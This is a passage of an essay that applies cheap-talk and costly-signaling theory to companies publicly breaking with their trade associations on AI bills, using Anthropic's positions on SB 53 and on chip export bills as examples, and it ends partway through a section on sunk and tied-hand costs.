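# Costly Signals and Cheap Talk in Corporate Political Dissent

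## Companies, trade associations and the problem of believing dissent

Companies pay dues to trade associations, which lobby in the name of their industry. Members sometimes disagree with their association, and a few do so in public. Political dissent here means a company's open departure from the position of its industry or of an association it belongs to. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such dissent is sincere, because a company can have good reasons to voice a disagreement it doesn't feel.

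California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In *SB 53* (2025), the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized positions on the bill for a hearing on September 11, 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported it. TechNet, an association of technology companies, opposed it unless it was amended. But Anthropic had joined TechNet before October 2024. Assuming that its membership had not lapsed, Anthropic was asking legislators to pass the bill while its dues helped to pay for lobbyists who were asking them not to pass it without amendments.

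A legislator could draw any of three conclusions. Anthropic may have wanted the bill but been outnumbered by TechNet's other members. It may have expected the bill to pass anyway and wanted the credit. Or it may have wanted a weaker bill than it was willing to request in its own name, and been content to let TechNet request it.

That last possibility is less far-fetched than it may sound. The legislature had already dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet the opposition's concerns. A large developer benefits from the lower penalty whether it fought the bill or endorsed it. The committee's analysis contains no evidence that Anthropic wanted any of these changes, but the company's public position could have looked exactly the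 same if it had.

### The associations and their members

Four associations matter most for AI policy in the United States. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington group, represents 80 companies, according to its senior vice president's testimony to a Senate committee (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). TechNet has more than 100 members and lobbies in state capitals as well as in Washington. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is over 50 years old and campaigns for a single national AI standard in place of state laws. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed SB 53 outright.

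The discussion below refers repeatedly to six AI developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Their trade association memberships are only partly public, and some of the evidence is older than the rest.

| Developer | ITI | TechNet | CCIA | Chamber of Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Left, September 2026 | Joined before October 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Member, September 2026 | Joined before October 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
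| Google | Member, September 2026 | Council seat, 2026 | On its 2025 list | On its 2025 list |
| Meta | On its 2025 list | On its 2025 list | On its 2025 list | Not on its 2025 list |
| Microsoft | On its fiscal 2024 list | Not on that list | Not on that list | Not on that list |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The ITI entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported Anthropic's departure. TechNet announced Anthropic and OpenAI as new members, but the announcements don't show whether either company still belongs. In TechNet's *Member Announcements*, both come before a group of companies, including the chipmaker TSMC, whose arrival Axios (2024) reported in October 2024.

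The other entries rely on companies' own disclosures, so a missing membership can mean little. Meta calls its list "representative", so it may be incomplete. The lowest band on Microsoft's list starts at $25,000, so a cheaper membership would not appear. Microsoft's list is also old, although it covers fiscal 2024, the newest year available for download from the company's *Public policy engagement*.

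Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* shows that the company funds all five business groups that the California committee named as opposing SB 53 or wanting it amended: TechNet, CCIA, the Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Meta lists four of them. Anthropic's awkward position on SB 53 was therefore not unique, and any large technology company that endorses an AI bill is likely to be paying dues to groups that oppose it.

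### How an association arrives at a position

The consulting firm Accenture publishes unusually exact figures for its trade association dues. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists $250,000 in dues to ITI, of which $43,750 went to lobbying, and $130,050 to TechNet, of which $39,015 did. Companies know the split because US tax law does not let them deduct lobbying expenses. Microsoft's *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process US* commits the company to asking annually for the lobbying figure from each association it pays $25,000 or more.

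Microsoft reported that $81,375 of its fiscal 2024 dues to ITI was non-deductible, and gave its total dues only as a range, $100,000 to $499,000. If ITI spent 17.5% of Microsoft's dues on lobbying, the same share as for Accenture, Microsoft paid $465,000 in total. These are small sums for companies of this size.

In return, members get a staff of lobbyists and some say in what the lobbyists ask for. TechNet says its staff advocate for "member-endorsed positions" in meetings, letters and testimony. A federal policy committee meets every month to discuss priority legislation. All members get a weekly report on TechNet's work on priority issues, so a company can hardly claim it did not know about that work. TechNet also runs political action committees, which raise money for candidates.

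Some members have more influence than others. TechNet's top body is a ten-person Executive Council, which in 2026 included Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and an Amazon executive, but nobody from the other five developers. It is unclear whether the council decides positions on particular bills, but it still seems reasonable to hold a company with a seat on it more responsible for what TechNet advocates than a company that only pays dues.

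"Member-endorsed" also leaves open how many members have to endorse. If ITI is any guide, it cannot mean all of them. In September 2026 ITI asked Congress to strip three chip export bills from the annual defense bill. Anthropic supported all three and left ITI. An ITI spokesperson then told Axios that the request reflected a "broad consensus position of the ITI membership". That can be true, since one objector in 80 does not break a broad consensus. But a legislator reading a letter on ITI's letterhead cannot tell whether one member objected or twenty.

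### Why a member might prefer not to speak

Axios observed in 2024 that companies join a group like TechNet for support and "to fight off any bills they don't want". Fighting a bill through an association is attractive when the bill is popular. Suppose a safety bill would cost a developer money, but opposing it would look bad to the developer's employees and customers, and to lawmakers it has to deal with on other matters. If the association defeats the bill, the developer saves as much as if it had done the work itself, and all the members share the blame. The developer can stay quiet, or even endorse the bill if it is fairly sure the association will win.

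There are innocent explanations too. TechNet's state team worked on 775 bills in 2024, and no member can have agreed with it on every one. Accenture's $39,015 works out to about $50 a bill, before counting any federal work. The calculation is crude, but it shows why paying dues reveals so little about what a company thinks of any one bill. Meta makes a similar point in its own defense, saying that it does not always agree with the groups it belongs to and that membership "should not be viewed as an endorsement" of their policies. The disclaimer is reasonable, but a company that fully agreed with its associations and preferred not to say so publicly could use the same one.

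A trade association's support can be valuable, as Anthropic found in early 2026. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with government contractors. ITI wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that it was "concerned", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026). Nine days later ITI, TechNet, CCIA and a fourth group, signing as Industry Trade Associations (2026), asked a federal court to suspend the designation, but specified that they were not defending Anthropic's side of the contract dispute. A company that values such help may tolerate a lot of lobbying it dislikes.

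### Silence, private objection, public dissent and exit

A member that disagrees with its association has roughly four options, and they differ in how much an outsider can see.

Silence is the easiest way for a company to dissent from its trade association. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names supporters of a plan by Senator Ted Cruz that includes the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The list includes the trade associations ITI and TechNet, as well as Meta and Microsoft in their own names, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. An outsider cannot tell whether those three disliked the plan, had no view, or liked it and saw no reason to sign when their associations already had.

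A company can object privately within its trade association, for instance at a policy committee meeting. This may well be the most effective option, since it can change the association's position before it is published. When an association opposes a bill "unless amended" rather than outright, a member's objection might be the reason. But legislators do not attend these meetings, so a company that later claims to have objected is asking them to take its word for it.

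A company that dissents publicly, by testifying for the bill or writing a letter, puts its disagreement on the record. Legislators can then set its position beside the association's, as the California committee did with SB 53. But the company remains a member, and its money still helps fund the association's lobbying.

Leaving a trade association ends that arrangement, and Anthropic's departure from ITI is the clearest example among the six developers. A company that leaves saves its dues, so any sacrifice must be the access and support it gives up.

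### What it takes for dissent to be credible

Economists and political scientists call the party that knows something and communicates it the sender, and the party that has to decide what to believe the receiver. Here the sender is usually a company and the receiver is usually a legislator. The sender's type is the private characteristic that the receiver wants to learn. For SB 53, the type is whether Anthropic really wanted the bill to become law.

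Dissent is credible to the extent that an insincere company would not have dissented in the same way. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company wants a bill, and that companies that want such bills endorse them 90% of the time. If companies that do not want them still endorse them 60% of the time for the good publicity, an endorsement should raise the legislator's estimate only to 60%. If those companies endorse them just 10% of the time, the same endorsement should raise the estimate to 90%. An endorsement's credibility therefore depends less on its wording than on how much an insincere company would lose by issuing it.

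Whether a company sincerely supports a law is a separate question from whether the law is good. Supporters of the chip export bills argue that the bills would keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools away from China's military and AI labs, while ITI argues that they would hurt American companies in world markets. Anthropic's resignation is evidence that the company means its support, but it is almost no evidence of which side is right about the bills' effects. Sincerity doesn't imply a noble motive either, since a company may truly want a law because it would burden competitors more.

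A company's sincerity matters to legislators mainly because companies know things that legislators do not, such as what compliance would cost. If a developer that would have to obey a safety law really wants it, the law is probably bearable, at least for a developer of that size. An insincere endorsement gives legislators no such information.

### The bills

The dissent examined here concerns a few measures. The descriptions of state laws on frontier models (the most capable AI systems) mostly follow *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026.

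- California SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on developers and on the firms that supply their computing power, and included a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- California SB 53, its much lighter successor, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and obliges developers of frontier models to report critical incidents to the state. Newsom signed it in September 2025.
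- New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.
- Illinois SB 3444 deals with developers' liability for catastrophic harm. It is a different bill from Illinois SB 315, which the state approved in 2026 and which makes outside evaluations compulsory.
- Massachusetts S. 2630, still under discussion in mid-2026, resembles SB 53 and leaves outside audits optional.
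- The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It raises the issue of preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject. The original text would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, announced a rewrite under which more protective state laws would survive, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
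- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress, and allow time for review, before it approves licenses to export sensitive chips to adversary nations.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, to counter smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

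## Cheap talk: when a statement without a cost can inform

Most of what a company tells legislators about a bill costs it nothing to say. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. The message doesn't commit the sender to anything, and the receiver can't check it.

Cheap talk can be true, and it can have large consequences. As Farrell and Rabin note, words affect payoffs only through the listener's response. If a misinformed legislator would write a rule that both she and the company would dislike, the company has a reason to inform her.

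Verifiable disclosure differs from cheap talk because the sender can withhold evidence but can't invent it. A company with audited figures showing that compliance costs $40 million can publish them or keep quiet, but it can't produce audited figures showing $400 million. This makes silence informative. In the draft paper *Informational Lobbying and Counter-Lobbying over Budgets*, De Figueriedo and Cameron (2015) model lobbies that look for evidence about a project and reveal only good news. Suppose the project is as likely to be good as bad, and the lobby has an 80% chance of finding out which. If the lobby then shows the legislature nothing, the chance that the project is good falls from one in two to one in six. Cheap talk allows no such inference, because a company with bad news can use the same words as a company with good news.

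An enforceable promise, such as a contract, changes what the company will want to do later, while an unenforceable one is only cheap talk about intentions. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such talk. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to follow through.

Suppose two members of a trade association are considering publicly opposing its position on a bill. If both go public, the association changes its position, which is the best result for each. A member that goes public alone annoys the association and achieves little. The promise "we will speak out if you do" is self-committing, because a member that expects the other to speak would rather speak too. But it isn't self-signaling if a member that plans to stay quiet also gains a little from the other's dissent,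 and so has reason to make the same promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such a promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin, who use two hunters as their example, acknowledge the argument's force but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

### How strict a rule can a company bear?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides' interests partly conflict. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture derives the simplest version step by step. That version fits a company advising a legislator on how lenient to make a rule.

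Leniency runs from 0, the strictest rule under discussion, to 1, the most lenient. The company knows *t*, the leniency the legislator would choose if she knew the true cost of compliance. The legislator knows only that *t* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She hears the company's message and chooses a policy *y*. Her loss is (*y* − *t*)², so she wants *y* to equal *t*. The company's loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so its ideal policy is *t* + *b*. The bias *b*, which both sides know, measures the conflict of interest. Both agree that higher costs justify a more lenient rule, but the company always wants a little more leniency than the legislator.

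The company won't be completely honest here. If the legislator believed any number it gave her, it would report *t* + *b* and get exactly the rule it wanted. If she subtracted something from its reports, it would add the same amount back. But this argument only rules out precise reports. If the company can choose only between a few vague messages, every available exaggeration may be too large to benefit it.

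Suppose the company can send one of two messages. It says "we can bear a strict rule" if *t* is below some cutoff *a*, and "we need a lenient rule" if *t* is above it. We can find *a* in four steps.

1. A legislator who hears "strict" knows that *t* lies between 0 and *a*. Her best policy is the average, *a*/2. If she hears "lenient", her best policy is (*a* + 1)/2.
2. A company exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise companies just to one side of it would want to switch.
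3. That company's ideal policy is *a* + *b*. Because its losses are symmetric, it is indifferent only if *a* + *b* lies halfway between the two policies, which means that *a* + *b* = *a*/2 + 1/4.
4. Solving for the cutoff gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

The cutoff has to be above 0, so the two messages work only if *b* is below 1/4. With a larger bias, nothing the company says can inform the legislator. Kartik (2005) proved in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that, except in knife-edge cases, visibly burning money can't make talk influential where it otherwise would not be.

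With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two policies are 0.15 and 0.65. A company at *t* = 0.2 wants a policy of 0.3. It tells the truth and gets 0.15, which is somewhat too strict, because exaggerating would get it 0.65, which is further from what it wants.

An equilibrium with *k* messages exists only if *b* is below 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)), so a smaller bias allows more messages. Each range of *t* is longer than the one before it by 4*b*. The table applies these formulas and compares the legislator's expected loss with her expected loss if she ignored the company.

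| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Ranges of *t* the legislator can tell apart | Cut in her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

Even coarse talk can therefore help a legislator a lot. It helps the company just as much, since the company's expected loss is always hers plus *b*². She learns more from the admission "we can bear a strict rule" than from the complaint "we need a lenient rule". At *b* = 0.1, the admission narrows *t* to 30% of the scale, while the complaint leaves 70% of it open.

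The legislator may still ignore the company, because there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which she doesn't listen and the company has no reason to choose its words carefully. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie, because people start from the ordinary meaning of what the speaker says and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives more formal reasons, based partly on how players learn, for expecting the informative outcome.

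### Where the model stops fitting

The result depends on the company disliking a rule that is too lenient. That can be realistic, since a developer may worry that a rival's accident will discredit the whole industry, or that a weak state law will lead to a harsher one. But a company that wants as little regulation as possible will always ask for the most lenient rule, so a legislator should ignore the request.

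A bigger difficulty is that the legislator is assumed to know *b*. When a company breaks with its trade association, she is trying to find out *b*. Whether Anthropic really wanted SB 53 is a question about how far its interests were from those of the bill's supporters, and only secondarily about compliance costs. A company can't settle that question by saying its interests are close to the legislator's. Every company wants her to think so, because she would then give more weight to everything else it told her.

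### Why "we support thoughtful regulation" conveys nothing

Farrell and Rabin illustrate the problem with the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when her prospective employer does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job if she were able but be miserable in it if she were less able, she tells the truth about her ability and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is able either way, and the employer learns nothing from her statement.

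A company gains goodwill by saying "We support thoughtful regulation" whether it wants a safety bill or hopes to kill it. It gives up nothing, because it can later oppose any particular bill by saying it isn't thoughtful. Suppose 90% of companies that want the bill use the phrase, and so do 90% of those that don't want it. A legislator who thought there was a 50% chance that a company wanted the bill should still think so after hearing the phrase. Her estimate should also stay at 50% if the company doesn't use the phrase, since 10% of each group leave it out.

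In *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, Foster (2020) uses "symbolic politics" to mean public actions that are "both costless and inherently inconsequential", such as campaign statements and cosponsoring bills. Foster notes that such actions seem at first unlikely to communicate anything credibly. When a company endorses a specific bill instead of praising regulation in general, a legislator can at least compare the endorsement with the association's letter. But the endorsement is still cheap talk if the company expects the bill to fail, or to pass regardless of what the company says.

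Comparisons can be more informative than praise. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of graduate lecture notes, describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but can credibly say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A legislator could similarly ask a developer whether outside audits or incident reports would do more good for the same money. A developer that only wants to seem helpful has no reason to rank them falsely. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because even a slight private preference between the options could determine the answer. For instance, a developer that already pays for audits might recommend them because its rivals don't pay for them.

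### Repeated dealings

Companies and legislators usually deal with each other more than once. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives and can learn about them only from what the sender does. The sender becomes credible by being accurate repeatedly. But Sobel also describes when a sender benefits from using that reputation to mislead the receiver, which is a serious problem for legislators.

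Suppose a legislator's trust is worth $2 million a year to a company, because she accepts some of its amendments on its word. Misleading her about a minor bill would save the company $1 million, so it tells the truth. Misleading her about a major bill would save it $15 million, so honesty would pay only if it expected more than seven further years of her trust. An insincere company could therefore have a spotless record until the bill that matters most, which makes candor on small bills weaker evidence of candor on large ones than it seems.

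Reputation also works only if listeners later learn whether a statement was true. If a company says a bill would drive it out of California, legislators can check the claim only if the bill passes. They may never be able to check a claim that the company objected in an association's closed policy committee. Announcements about a company's own next move are easier to check. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies a patient player who announces an intended action to a series of opponents before acting, and who can become known for keeping its word. If a company tells a legislator that it will testify on Tuesday against its association's position, she will know by Wednesday whether it did.

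### Telling employees one thing and legislators another

A company's employees may want it to support a safety bill, while some legislators reward companies that resist regulation. In private, the company can tell each group what that group wants to hear, so a sensible listener in either group should ignore what the company says.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a public statement can be credible even when a private statement to either audience would not be. In public, the sender has to weigh both audiences' reactions, and a lie that would help it with one may hurt it with the other. The figures below, again invented, give the company's gain when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

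| Audience that believes the truth | Company wants the bill | Company does not want the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | +3 | −3 |
| Legislators who dislike regulation | −2 | +4 |
| Both at once | +1 | +1 |

Each audience on its own gives one type of company a reason to lie. With both listening, both types do better by telling the truth, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. But this depends on the payoffs. If the +4 were +2, a company that doesn't want the bill would lose 1 by admitting it in public. It would endorse the bill like everyone else, and the public endorsement would be as uninformative as the private ones. A public statement that annoys somebody is therefore informative only if the annoyance matters more than the applause to a company that doesn't mean it.

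Making a statement in public can even make it uninformative. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and their examples include letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the person they describe will read them. A developer might privately admit to one legislator that a reporting rule would cost it little, but not say so at a hearing, where lawmakers in other states would also hear it.

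A company may also prefer that nobody knows where it stands. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate will stay as long as she has a fair chance, so the boss says nothing and keeps both. A company is in a similar position if its employees assume it supports a bill and its political allies assume it does not. Calling for "thoughtful regulation" lets both groups keep their assumptions, since employees can focus on "regulation" and the allies on "thoughtful".

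*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, provides some experimental support for the general point. In laboratory versions of such games, senders conveyed more information when theory allowed them to be credible than when it predicted only babbling, and adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the first.

### An opponent who can contradict

Legislators usually hear from more than one side. In theory, a receiver can get two informed senders to reveal everything by punishing both whenever their reports differ. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and doubts that it is robust, since an honest mistake by either sender would get both punished. The economist Marco Battaglini has a more promising result for policies with at least two dimensions. If the senders' biases point in different directions, the receiver can rely on each sender for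 the part of the question in which that sender has no stake. A legislator might ask a chipmaker about model audits and a model developer about chip tracking. But companies tend to know most about the matters in which they have the most at stake.

An opponent with evidence is more useful than one with only a different opinion. If a developer tells Massachusetts legislators that it can't report incidents within 72 hours, a safety group can ask how it meets that deadline in New York. But no safety group knows whether a developer privately wants a bill to fail. The developer's trade association might know, from what the developer said in the association's committee meetings. But the association depends on the developer's dues, and has little reason to embarrass a member that publicly endorsed the bill while privately helping to oppose it.

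### Statements against interest

A company biased toward leniency has no obvious reason to pretend that it can bear a strict rule. Wolitzky reports that economists have used this intuition to argue against babbling. Take *b* = 0.1 again, and suppose the legislator ignores the company and sets the policy at 0.5. A company at *t* = 0 wants 0.1. If it could convince her that the strictest rule is bearable, she would choose 0, which is much closer to 0.1. Only companies with *t* below 0.15 would prefer 0 to 0.5, so she has good reason to believe that a company that says the strictest rule is bearable has low costs.

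In practice, it is hard to know what a company's interest is. Suppose a safety law would cost a large developer $5 million a year and cost a smaller rival a much larger share of its revenue. The law may leave the large developer better off, even though its endorsement looks like a sacrifice.

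## Costly signals: when an act separates the sincere from the insincere

A legislator who learns little from what a company says can look at what it gives up. Economists have studied such sacrifices formally since 1973, when Michael Spence published a model of job applicants whose ability employers can't observe. As de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) summarize the idea in *Money talks?*, able applicants can prove their ability by getting a costly but useless education.

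A degree is convincing evidence of ability only if it takes less effort from able applicants than from others. Suppose it takes $20,000 worth of effort from an able applicant and $60,000 worth from a less able one, and employers pay graduates $40,000 more. Only the able applicant gains by enrolling. If the degree took $20,000 worth of effort from everyone, everyone would enroll and employers would learn nothing about ability from it.

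A political donation costs an insincere company as much as a sincere one, so it can help tell them apart only if they gain different amounts from making it.

### The separating condition

Suppose a company is considering a public act in support of a bill. Let *R* be what it gains if legislators conclude that it wants the bill rather than that it doesn't. Let *v* be what it gains or loses because the act changes the bill's chances, and let *c* be the cost of the act. The company gains overall from the act if *R* + *v* is greater than *c*.

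Types separate when they act differently and so reveal themselves. That happens here if the act pays for a sincere company (*s*) but not for an insincere one (*i*):

*R*ₛ + *v*ₛ − *c*ₛ > 0 > *R*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ

If both companies would pay the same cost and get the same reputational gain, the condition becomes simpler:

*R* + *v*ᵢ < *c* < *R* + *v*ₛ

For example, suppose a company can buy advertisements that raise a safety bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points. The law would be worth $100 million to a sincere company and would cost an insincere one $100 million, so the advertisements' effect on the bill is worth $10 million to the first and −$10 million to the second. Either company would gain $15 million if legislators believed it was sincere, perhaps through easier recruitment and a better hearing on other bills. The advertisements therefore separate the two companies if they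 cost between $5 million and $25 million, because only the sincere company would gain by buying them.

The table shows what each company would net if legislators believed whoever paid.

| Value of legislators' belief | Payment | Sincere company nets | Insincere company nets | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15m | $3m | +$22m | +$2m | Both |
| $15m | $20m | +$5m | −$15m | Only the sincere company |
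| $15m | $30m | −$5m | −$25m | Neither |
| $40m | $20m | +$30m | +$10m | Both |
| $40m | $35m | +$15m | −$5m | Only the sincere company |

The size of a donation alone proves little about whether a company sincerely supports a bill. If being believed by legislators is worth $15 million to the company, a $20 million donation proves sincerity, because an insincere company would lose money by making it. If being believed is worth $40 million, an insincere company will also donate $20 million, even though the money helps a bill it dislikes.

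Comparing the donation with the donor's revenue doesn't show whether the donor is sincere. An insincere company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice $20 million, but it still wouldn't spend that much on a reputation worth $15 million. Size matters mainly because large companies tend to have more to gain from legislators' trust, so it takes a larger donation to separate the sincere ones from the insincere.

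In practice a legislator has to guess *R*. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be $15 million or $40 million, and that there is a 50% chance that the company is sincere. A sincere company would pay $20 million in either case, and an insincere one only if *R* is $40 million. Seeing the payment should raise her estimate from 50% to 67%. A $35 million payment would settle the question, but a sincere company would make it only if *R* were $40 million, so its absence should lower her estimate only to 33%. (This treats *R* as fixed. A legislator who is only half convinced would presumably reward the company less.)

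The range of payments that separates the companies is $20 million wide whatever the value of *R*, because its width is the difference between *v*ₛ and *v*ᵢ. If the advertisements had no effect on the bill, the range would disappear. So a company that donates once a bill is certain to pass tells legislators almost nothing about its sincerity, however much it gives. A smaller donation in a close fight can be better evidence, because an insincere company that made it would risk the outcome it wants.

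An act can also separate companies because it costs them different amounts, as in Spence's model. Suppose a developer volunteers for an outside safety audit. A developer with sound practices pays $3 million for the audit, while one with poor practices must also spend $30 million fixing what the auditors would find. If a good reputation is worth $15 million, only the sound developer volunteers. But this separates developers by their safety practices, and a developer with excellent practices may still not want a law that requires audits.

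### Adding burned money to cheap talk

Burned money is a visible expense that buys the sender nothing except the receiver's belief. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) contrasts it with signals like Spence's, whose cost depends on the sender's type. Burning $1 million costs every company $1 million, so it can separate types only when some gain more than others from convincing the receiver. It could not separate the two companies in the example above, because both gain equally from legislators' belief and burning money doesn't affect the bill.

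*Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the company burn money as well as talk. The legislator's ideal policy is *t* and the company's is *t* + *b*. If the legislator chooses policy *y*, the company loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)² plus the amount it burns. A company asking for a lenient rule will burn more if its compliance costs are high, because a strict rule would hurt it more.

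The legislator can even learn *t* exactly if the amount burned rises with *t* at the right rate. Suppose she infers *t* from the money burned and sets the policy there, which is *b* below what the company wants. If the company exaggerated the leniency it needs by a small amount *e*, it would cut its loss by about 2*be*. To remove the temptation, exaggerating by *e* must require burning another 2*be*, so a company at *t* burns 2*bt*.

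Suppose that *b* = 0.1 and that a policy a full scale-length away from the company's ideal would cost it $100 million. A company at *t* = 0.5 burns $10 million and a company at *t* = 1 burns $20 million. The legislator then learns *t* exactly, but the company's total loss averages $11 million over all values of *t*. With the two free messages that cheap talk allows at this bias, the average loss would be about $4.1 million. If the legislator ignored the company, the average loss would be $9.3 million, so on average the company would rather be ignored than prove its costs exactly.

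Karamychev and Visser (2011) conclude more generally in *An Optimal Signaling Equilibrium* that the sender's best equilibrium never involves burning money to reveal every type. With the evenly distributed costs and squared losses used here, the sender often does best by talking and burning nothing. Burning some money can help only when interests are close enough for talk to support at least three messages.

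Austen-Smith and Banks found that adding burned money greatly increases the number of possible equilibria. The pure cheap-talk equilibria survive, because the legislator may ignore the money. Other equilibria combine words and money. At *b* = 0.1, for example, companies below 0.2 can say they can bear a strict rule, and companies between 0.2 and 0.8 can say they need a lenient one. Companies above 0.8 also ask for leniency, but burn between $15 million and $19 million to show that their need is extreme.

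Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem was that a group of companies that separate by burning money can always be added at the top of the scale without losing any of the free messages. Kartik found an error in their proof, which left out the fact that when a cutoff between two messages moves, the policies on either side of it move too. The theorem holds for the simple version used here, but in general Kartik could add the group only by giving up one of the free messages. The company can still reveal everything by burning money, even when its bias is so large that talk conveys nothing.

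Kartik also proved Austen-Smith and Banks's conjecture that when a company can burn only a very small amount of money, every equilibrium is close to one of pure cheap talk. We therefore shouldn't expect token payments to add much to a company's words.

### Words and money in the laboratory

Theory allows so many outcomes that it can't predict whether people will use words or money. To find out, De Haan and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 220 people at the University of Amsterdam. Half were senders and half receivers, and they played 45 rounds with changing partners.

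In each round the sender saw a random number between 0 and 10. The sender sent the receiver a free message, also between 0 and 10, and could burn up to 100 points. The receiver saw the message and the amount burned, then chose a number. Receivers earned 60 points minus the squared distance between their choice and the true number. Senders wanted the receiver to choose a number 1, 2 or 4 higher than the true one, depending on the treatment, and lost any points they burned. These biases correspond to *b* = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so cheap talk should convey nothing at the largest bias.

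The table gives results for the last 20 rounds, when the players had experience. A correlation of 1 with the true number would mean perfect information, and 0 would mean none.

| Sender's bias | Message and true number | Money burned and true number | Receiver's choice and true number | The same, predicted for talk alone | Senders with numbers above 7.5 who burned money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
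| 1 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0 | 42% |

Senders preferred words to burning points. They exaggerated, but less than they could have, and receivers discounted what they heard. At a bias of 1, no sender burned more than 5 points. As the bias grew and words became less useful, senders with high numbers burned more. At a bias of 4, 14% of senders with numbers above 7.5 burned more than 10 points.

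Burning money made senders more credible. Among senders who claimed a number above 9, those who burned more exaggerated less, and receivers discounted their claims less. At a bias of 1, each extra point burned went with 0.54 points less exaggeration and 0.52 points less discounting. At a bias of 4, the figures were 0.15 and 0.09, so receivers adjusted somewhat less than they should have. Only senders with numbers above 7.5 earned more on average when they burned money than when they didn't, most clearly at the largest bias (7.9 points versus 5.5).

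De Haan and colleagues used a fourth treatment to check whether the players had failed to understand what burning money was for. For the first 20 rounds, 40 of the participants could communicate only by burning money. These senders did learn to burn more when their numbers were higher, though only about half as much as full separation required. Once they could also send free messages, they largely stopped using money to communicate.

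In the best-fitting model, senders dislike lying. That makes the results harder to apply to companies, since a professional lobbyist may be less reluctant to exaggerate than a student facing another student. The receivers also learned the true number after every round, whereas legislators may never learn what a company really wanted. I expect words to be less informative and money to matter more in politics than in this laboratory.

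### Sunk costs, tied hands, installments and recoverable costs

A sender who burns money loses it immediately, but other signals hurt the sender only later, or only if the sender breaks a promise. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a government to convince a rival that it is serious. It can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive at once, or it can tie its hands by making a public threat, so that voters will punish it for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

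*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more mechanisms by distinguishing when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. All four have corporate equivalents.

The $20 million a company spends on advertisements for a bill is a sunk cost, but the company can still lobby quietly a week later for amendments that weaken the bill.

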